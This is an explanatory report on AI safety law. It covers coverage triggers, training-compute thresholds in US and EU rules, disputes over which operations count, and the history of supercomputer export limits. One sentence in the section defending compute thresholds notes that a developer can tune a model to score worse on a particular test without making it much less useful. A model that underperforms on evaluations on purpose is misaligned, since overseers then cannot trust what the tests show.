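# AI safety rules triggered by who is affected and by what a model can do

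## What a coverage trigger does and how to judge whether it lasts

A regulatory statute's coverage trigger is the fact that brings a person, product or activity under the statute. Duties are what the statute then requires of people or firms, such as testing a product, reporting an accident or paying damages.

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in what triggers them. Some apply because of who is affected, such as a child using a chatbot or a job applicant rejected by an algorithm. Others apply because of the technology or its developer, such as how much computing went into a model, what tasks the model can perform, or how much the developer spends. Much of the argument over which trigger to choose is about how long it will last, since one that fits this year's technology may fail to cover next year's.

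A rule's trigger and its duties need not rest on the same thing. The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to protect children under 13, but its trigger depends partly on the channel used to collect their data. The duties fall only on operators of a commercial "website located on the Internet or an online service" who collect personal information there, and only if the service is directed to children or the operator actually knows that a user is a child. The U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022) requires such an operator to give notice of what it collects, obtain a parent's verifiable consent, let parents see the data and stop its use, and keep the data secure. A toy shop that records a child's name and address on a paper form has none of these duties under the Act.

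California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, aimed to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, harm that would fall largely on people who had never used the model. Its trigger, however, was the computing power a developer used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate a law's trigger from its substance for this reason, and show that a legislature can combine a trigger based on a model with rules about its developer. A statute could cover any developer that has trained one very large model, and then regulate things that have little to do with that model, such as how the firm vets its staff or guards its algorithmic secrets.

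### The kinds of trigger

A capability trigger applies a law to a model based on what the model can do. Regulators can measure this directly by testing the model, or they can use a proxy, usually a compute threshold, which is a fixed amount of training computation above which the law applies. Both methods are meant to identify "frontier models", the most capable models of their time, though each law defines that term differently.

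An entity-based trigger depends on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. A channel-based trigger depends on a device, a type of service or a way of releasing a product, such as the websites that COPPA covers. An affected-party trigger depends on who uses the system, is judged by it or is harmed by it.

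That last group contains people in different positions. Some use the system, such as a child talking to a chatbot or a patient asking it about a symptom. Others never chose it, such as a job applicant whose file an employer's software rejects or a bystander in an attack that a model helped someone plan. A law that counts users, or that gives rights only to consumers, can protect everyone who uses a system but nobody else it affects. This gap matters most for the gravest risks, where the victims may have no dealings with the developer or its customers.

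### What compute measures

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think-tank memo, compares the FLOP count to the number of bead movements on an abacus. Compute thresholds count total operations, not speed, although the same abbreviation often stands for operations per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run totals about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked.

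This total is the model's training compute. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a request. For some years lawmakers could ignore inference compute, because a model's abilities were mostly settled by the end of training. That became less true with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a model of this type does reliably better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

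*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses hypothetical figures to illustrate how large the effect could be. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. Neither the European threshold nor the Biden order's would reflect this difference, because neither counts the compute used for inference.

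### Stand-ins for risk

Legislators care about harm, but harm that has not happened yet is hard to measure, so they write rules based on something easier to measure that tends to accompany it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

The link between compute and capability can weaken independently of the link between capability and risk. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less training compute, so compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. The risk from a model with a given level of capability depends on where and how people use it. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare heavy pickup trucks that attentive drivers take through a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with small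 Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. Similarly, they argue, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge one that stays in a research lab.

This is a good argument against using compute to measure everyday harms like bias and unreliable answers. It is weaker against using compute as a sign that a model might do something new and catastrophic, and Frazier and Reddie concede that compute may be a rough guide in areas such as synthetic biology. The indicator they prefer, training data, is also a proxy, and outsiders can seldom inspect it.

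The law uses stand-ins all the time, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, so a trigger isn't flawed just because it relies on one. A trigger that named dangerous properties directly would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Attempts to do without a numerical threshold show why one is practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). It acknowledges that this kind of definition has problems, and says they help explain why regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending.

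Researchers disagree about whether compute is a good enough trigger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favor compute thresholds if governments implement them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

When a trigger's stand-in does not match its target, the trigger can be underinclusive, missing cases the law was meant to reach, or overinclusive, catching cases it was not meant to reach. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates both errors with an old classroom rule, "no vehicles in the park", whose purpose is to cut noise and pollution. The rule would needlessly ban a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it might not cover a noisy hovercar that flies above the park rather than through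 it.

The park authority could instead enact its goal directly by banning disturbing noise. But visitors and judges would have to decide case by case what counts as disturbing, and the rule would not cover fumes. Bennett Moses concludes that a rule can hardly ever be both perfectly clear and perfectly targeted, so rule-makers usually have to trade one against the other.

Legislators drafting SB 1047 guarded first against covering too few models and then against covering too many. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to match what such a model could do in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the second clause guarded against underinclusion, because it would have caught capable models trained on less compute. The final bill dropped that clause and added a condition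 that training cost more than $100 million, which guarded against overinclusion because computing gets cheaper and ordinary firms might one day be able to afford 10^26 FLOP.

### Two ways of sorting thresholds

A few months after the veto, a working group that Newsom had convened considered scope in general terms. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and whoever exceeds it faces more scrutiny. The report sorts the possible quantities into four classes and gives each a precedent from outside AI.

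| Class | Possible measure for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from US rules on logging workplace injuries |
| Cost | Compute-related cost of building the model | Plants need a Clean Air Act permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts |
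| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose, by default, the class of trigger that matches the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare startups should look at headcount or revenue, and one that fears misuse should look at test results. Three practical matters complicate the choice. The first is when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can get test results only once it has a model, and it can measure impact only after release. A law can hardly require care in choosing training data from a firm that learns it is covered after the model is trained. The second is whether people agree on how to measure the quantity, and the third is whether anyone outside the firm can check it. To illustrate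 the third, the paper cites an earlier AI rule in New York, which let firms decide for themselves whether it applied to them and met with widespread "null compliance".

They are lukewarm about compute, which they would use, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter to find developers that may deserve a closer look. They also want regulators to be able to replace the metric, not just raise the threshold.

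The Institute for Law & AI starts with the wording of definitions and identifies five elements. Technical inputs include training compute, the number of a model's parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and the size of its dataset. Capabilities and risk are separate elements, and risk is more directly relevant but harder to measure. Deployment context includes how many users a model has and whether only the military will use it. The Institute thinks this element is not enough on its own.

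Under the remaining, epistemic element, coverage depends on how well regulators understand the model. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires a license for any "new" chemical, defined as one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A similar definition for AI would not need rewriting, because models would drop out of it as they became familiar, but someone would have to maintain the list.

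The two schemes overlap, but one classes compute as a cost and the other as a technical input. Only the California scheme covers the size of the developer, and only the Institute's covers novelty. Neither has a class for who the affected person is. Bommasani and colleagues come closest, since their impact class includes the use of models for decisions about jobs, housing or criminal justice. The gap probably exists because both papers set out to define a group of advanced models, but a child's age is as much a coverage trigger as a count of operations. The lead limit in the table combines both kinds of trigger, because it depends on a property of the product but applies only when the product is for children.

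### A test of survival

Bennett Moses lists four problems that technical change can create for the law: a new activity may need its own law, existing rules may become uncertain, they may cover too much or too little, or the reason for them may disappear. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, ask whether the law applies, whether it still achieves its aim, and who should decide.

One example is a speed limit written for human drivers, which may or may not apply to a self-driving car. The reason for the limit may no longer hold if it was set because people react slowly, but it still holds if the limit was set to save fuel. Courts, legislatures and road-safety agencies each lack something they would need to settle the question well.

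From these distinctions comes a test with four parts. After a technical change:

1. Does the trigger still reach the cases it was meant to reach?
2. Does it do so without sweeping in many others?
3. Does it do so without a new statute?
4. Is it in a form that courts can apply?

Affected-party triggers can also fail the test. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers with a disability, which it defines as an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Genetic testing later made it possible to learn that a healthy person was likely to fall ill. In 1995 the federal employment commission took the view that the Act covered discrimination on that basis. But the Supreme Court, as Bennett Moses recounts, read "limits" in the present tense, which left out people whose impairment lay in the future. The trigger was a fact about a person, yet it failed the first part of the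 test. It also failed the third, since Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

The third part allows for updates that an agency makes under its existing powers. Those powers vary a good deal. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted, requires only an annual reassessment. A trigger that depends on an agency passes only as long as the agency keeps it up to date.

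The fourth part often conflicts with the first two. A court can establish whether a training run exceeded a given number of operations. It would have more trouble with the Biden order's broader definition, which depended on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". That phrase is closer to what the government feared, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that anyone could apply it objectively and with much certainty.

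### Anchor and wording

Even a trigger that passes all four parts may last for some reason other than its anchor, the kind of fact on which it rests. The law of murder, for example, is anchored to a harmed person, but it also doesn't specify the means of killing. Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that it is murder to kill someone with bare hands or with a newly invented device. Legislators therefore don't have to amend the law when a new weapon appears. If they had written "killing a person with a blade or a firearm", the anchor would have been the same, but the law would have needed constant amendment.

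Broad wording can also help triggers with other anchors last. COPPA's trigger depends partly on the channel, but "online service" is broad enough to cover products that nobody sold in 1998, and the Act's definition of the Internet extends to "any predecessor or successor protocols". The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so this part of its capability trigger changes as those models advance.

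Old laws that protect people tend to be broad, and recent laws about AI models tend to contain numbers. A privacy statute and a compute threshold therefore differ in breadth as well as in what triggers them, and either could explain why one lasts longer. It is fairer to compare rules of similar breadth, where the record allows it.

Crootof and Ard say that most existing law fits most new technology most of the time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, preferring the general tools of the common law to "bespoke but brittle rules" for each invention. Both points favor general wording, but they don't show that a rule about people will outlast an equally general rule about products or firms.

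Lawyers call a statute technology-neutral when its coverage does not depend on a particular technical method. Bennett Moses argues that such drafting cannot by itself keep a law working as technology changes. Courts, agencies and law-reform bodies have to keep working out how the words apply to new facts. A trigger that looks durable may therefore owe some of its durability to an agency that does this diligently.

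## How training-compute thresholds work

Three American states and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models, and all four laws use a compute threshold. A developer estimates how many operations a training run will take and adds any other computing the law counts. If the total exceeds the threshold, the law's duties apply. The main difficulty is deciding which operations count, because few of the laws specify this completely.

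### Estimating a training run

For the kind of neural network behind today's language models, engineers use the approximation

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 reflects how training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations for each. Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and for those N is the number in use.

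For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

Developers can use the formula before training begins because they need only a plan for the training run. The advantage of the hardware calculation in the previous section, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, is that the cloud company renting out the chips can do it too.

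In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They call the chip rental rate behind these estimates rather optimistic, and the estimates leave out staff and all computing other than the final large run. The estimates are still useful for comparing laws that set limits in dollars with laws that set them in operations.

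### The legal definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The Institute for Law & AI reads the order as defining the models it covered in two complementary ways, by these thresholds and by the broader test of dangerous performance described in the previous section. The order had no rule on which operations to count.

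California's SB 1047 used the same compute threshold to define a "covered model", plus the $100 million cost condition mentioned earlier. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to assess that cost at average market prices for cloud computing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have excluded models that only just passed the compute threshold.

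The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model by training it on more data. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. Fine-tuning with less computing created a "covered model derivative", which the original developer's safety plan had to allow for. Read literally, however, the clause counted the result of this smaller-scale fine-tuning as a derivative only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error, because it would have excluded the cheap fine-tuning that people do most often.

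SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, dropped the cost criterion and gives more detail on how to count operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the law would not cover a very large model that only predicts the weather.

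New York's RAISE Act initially used a definition closer to SB 1047's. The version the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted a model as a frontier model if it was made by knowledge distillation from one and its own compute cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

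Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amendments and takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeals both the cost condition and the distillation clause and adopts California's definition almost word for word. Illinois has the same definition in SB 315, now Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

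In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026, also starts from California's wording, but it counts compute used for any other "substantial" modification rather than any other "material" one. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (the trained parameters) or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. This makes the rule harder to apply, because releasing weights uses no training compute and there would be nothing to add to the total.

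The Trump administration's executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency rather than specifying a number, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which place it in the category of models with "systemic risk". Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. None of the American definitions allows a similar rebuttal.

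| Law or bill | Compute line | What the text counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Not specified | None |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Fine-tuning separately | Cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 10^26; no separate line for distilled models | Not specified for operations; only the final run for cost | Cost above $100 million; above $5 million for distilled models |
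| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Must be a foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | As above, but "substantial" modifications | Must be a foundation model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | All work before release that is meant to improve capabilities | General-purpose model; developer can rebut |

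### Which operations count

Engineers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied dataset. They leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterward. A developer that relied on such an estimate could therefore misjudge how the newer laws apply to it.

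If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model follows pre-training with 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.06 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that this can happen. SB 1047 would probably have treated the model differently, because its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models already covered.

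Heim and Koessler think the later stages of training should not count toward the threshold. Research linking compute to performance uses pre-training compute, so there is no evidence for using a combined total. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Many firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each would have to keep recalculating the total.

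Yet Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, the example model would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but the extra 1% of compute would raise its official total only from 3.60 × 10^25 to 3.64 × 10^25. Counting the later stages does little to correct for this when they use little compute. It matters much more when a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, as developers of reasoning models have done since Heim and Koessler wrote, so the state laws have the better rule for those models.

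The worry about repeated fine-tuning is easier to answer, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it over a weekend has not used that much computing power, even though the model itself is above the threshold. Cooley still advises companies that retrain or modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

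Europe and the United States differ more on synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text accompanying the law, includes the computing used to generate such data. The state definitions don't mention it. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, because the model isn't adjusted afterward. A 400-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^24. The training alone is below the European threshold, but the two together come to 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

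Developers also discard a lot of work when they train several versions of a model and keep the best, or abandon a run that goes wrong. The original RAISE Act limited its cost test to the final training run, and SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests that abandoned runs don't count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier disagree in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), because a developer that picks the best of several models has benefited from all of them.

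They would count everything the developer spends on making the model, including the cost of any "teacher" model used in distillation. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. If a law allowed the same accounting, developers could shift much of a project's computing to the teacher and report a small total for the student. New York's first version included a crude safeguard against this, but the amendments removed it.

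Casper and colleagues would exempt two things from the compute count. The first is open models and datasets that a developer gets free from someone else, because their history is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. The second is work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting this work would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to do less of it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that others could audit, since it is easy to describe ordinary product work as safety work.

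The European rule already comes close to this second exemption because it counts work intended to improve capabilities. SB 53 counts "any" later fine-tuning, which on its face includes fine-tuning for safety.

They also want cost and compute to be separate triggers, with either one enough to apply the rules. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while human-written data is expensive but takes none, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a model had to exceed both limits to be covered, so a developer could have avoided the rules by staying under either one.

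These differences in counting matter more the closer a model is to the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so small differences in method were not critical. At that rate, a 14% error equals about five weeks of growth. The bigger disputes matter more, because including the compute for synthetic data or a teacher model can double the total.

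### From the total to the duties

Some duties apply before a model has been trained. SB 1047 required developers to have cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down "before beginning to initially train a covered model", so a developer would have had to estimate whether its model would be covered. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. That developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses. Firms with larger revenues have further duties.

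The Biden order required developers to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on.

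A firm that crosses the compute threshold only during later training can't take precautions in a run that has already finished. This is a minor defect in a law that mainly requires disclosure at release, but it would be serious in a law like SB 1047.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from scaling laws, which are measured patterns showing that a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk because people can misuse them for worse things and more people will rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk, but defend it on practical grounds.

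Training compute is easy to calculate, and companies already estimate it carefully before training because large runs are expensive. Test results come later, when someone could already have stolen the model's weights. Abilities can also appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. If regulators wait for signs of a dangerous ability, they may have very little time to act before the ability itself appears.

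It is also hard to make a model's training compute look lower than it was. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test without making it much less useful, but training it on less compute with the same methods makes it less capable. Cloud companies can check the total from their own records without seeing the developer's data or designs. This argument is strongest for a single large run on rented machines and weaker for distillation and synthetic data, where the relevant computing may have been done earlier, in another project or at another company.

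Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms and university researchers. This protection shrinks as chips improve. Heim and Koessler estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that rate holds, a 10^26-operation training run that costs $70 million would cost about $35 million after 2.1 years and under $18 million after 4.2 years.

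They conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer review, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Cruder measures should trigger lighter, more reversible duties. They accept a few precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carry out a full risk assessment.

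They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Bias in hiring software comes from how an employer uses it, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size.

### The SB 1047 veto and Hooker's critique

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed and that were based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

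The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had also argued that summer, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform much larger old ones, and better training data or extra inference compute can raise a model's abilities. She expected fixed thresholds to go out of date soon.

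Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises real difficulties but misdescribes the purpose of existing thresholds. The Biden order and the AI Act used compute mostly to decide who must report and run tests, and for that purpose compute only needs to be roughly related to risk. Heim and Koessler expect this relationship to weaken gradually, which would give governments time to adjust, and they say other laws can deal with some of the dangerous small models.

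This is a good answer to Newsom's complaint about context. A law on mass-casualty risks does not have to cover hiring decisions, which other statutes can address. It is a weaker answer on small models. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the tests that would have revealed the danger, whereas later testing can correct the mistake of catching a harmless one. In Europe, the developer can also rebut the presumption. Defenders of compute as a filter should therefore want a fairly low threshold with light duties, and some way to cover models below it. The European threshold fits this description better than the American ones.

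SB 1047 based some requirements on a model's risk and others only on its training compute and cost. A developer had to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk and could not release it if it did. But every model that met the compute and cost thresholds needed a shutdown capability and a safety protocol, and the bill's definition of a covered model had no exemption for harmless ones.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but no minimum cost, so it covers some models that SB 1047 would not have covered. Its duties are much lighter. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models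 behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

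## How numerical limits on computing have aged

American export officials were setting numerical limits on computing long before any AI law did. They limited the speed of a machine, whereas AI laws limit the total operations in a training run, but both officials and lawmakers had to pick a number that would still separate dangerous cases from ordinary ones a few years later. The US government raised its limit for buyers in countries such as China and Russia five times between 1999 and 2002, and in 2006 it stopped using that measure of speed.

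### Export controls on fast computers

Governments use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, model missiles and break codes. In the 1990s, American companies therefore needed a Commerce Department license to sell computers above a certain speed to many countries. The department measured speed as "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

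To calculate the rating, an exporter took each processor's peak rate and multiplied it by

L = 1/3 + W/96

where W is the word length, the number of bits the processor handles at a time. A 64-bit processor got full credit and a 32-bit processor got two-thirds. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. A machine with 16 such processors, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS, came to 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 MTOPS. Anyone could work this out from a data sheet without switching the machine on, which is much the same advantage that training compute has today.

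In the early 1990s, U.S. export rules defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the government raised the threshold to 1,500. Two years later the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy almost anything without a license, while Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

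| Date of announcement or start | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in 30 months. Congress had made the limits harder to change in 1997, after news that the computer maker Silicon Graphics had sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. Exporters now had to notify the government of Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS, and a President who wanted to raise that level had to justify the change to Congress and wait 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

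The export limit could not stay fixed, partly because manufacturers had begun to build servers from several of the same microprocessors used in office computers. The performance rating of an ordinary business machine therefore rose with each new generation of chips. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer under the export rules.

In a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart explained when a limit of this kind can work. The limit has to be above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that important military work requires. As commodity chips improve, the lower bound rises and may eventually reach the upper one. The 1996 limits drew heavily on this study. In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, objected that the study had too little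 evidence for its conclusion that such machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them.

Clustering also weakened export limits on computer performance. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at NASA, linked 16 ordinary PC processors over an office network and ran them as one computer, which they called Beowulf. A buyer who copied them could keep every purchase under the limit and still build a machine well above it. In December 2000 the GAO concluded, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, that controls on individual machines could not stop countries from doing this.

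The GAO still thought the limit had some value. When the Bush administration raised it to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the agency complained that countries of concern could now buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. A cluster does well on problems that split into independent pieces but badly on problems where the processors must constantly exchange data. CTP did not reflect this difference because it measured arithmetic speed and largely left out how fast data moved.

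In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the rate by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in specialized supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second allowed a machine built from ordinary processors to reach 2.5 trillion actual operations, since 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The new formula made it easier than CTP had to distinguish a scientific supercomputer from a rack of office servers, but the limit still went out of date, and the department has had to raise it several times. By 2020 a single Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, could perform 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

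The export limits did well on only part of the test in this report's first section. Officials and courts could always apply them, and the executive could change them without a new statute, though sometimes slowly. But they came to cover desktop computers but not clusters, and raising the limits helped only with the desktops.

### Claude models below the American threshold

President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, more than any model known at the time had used in training. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI reports that the first model in its data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before. The threshold survived in state law, and California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months when Anthropic, the developer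 of the Claude models, provided the first good evidence of what the threshold was missing.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations of training compute. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, and that many had used "considerably less" than 10^26. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, in a post relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). This matters because SB 53 also counts that work.

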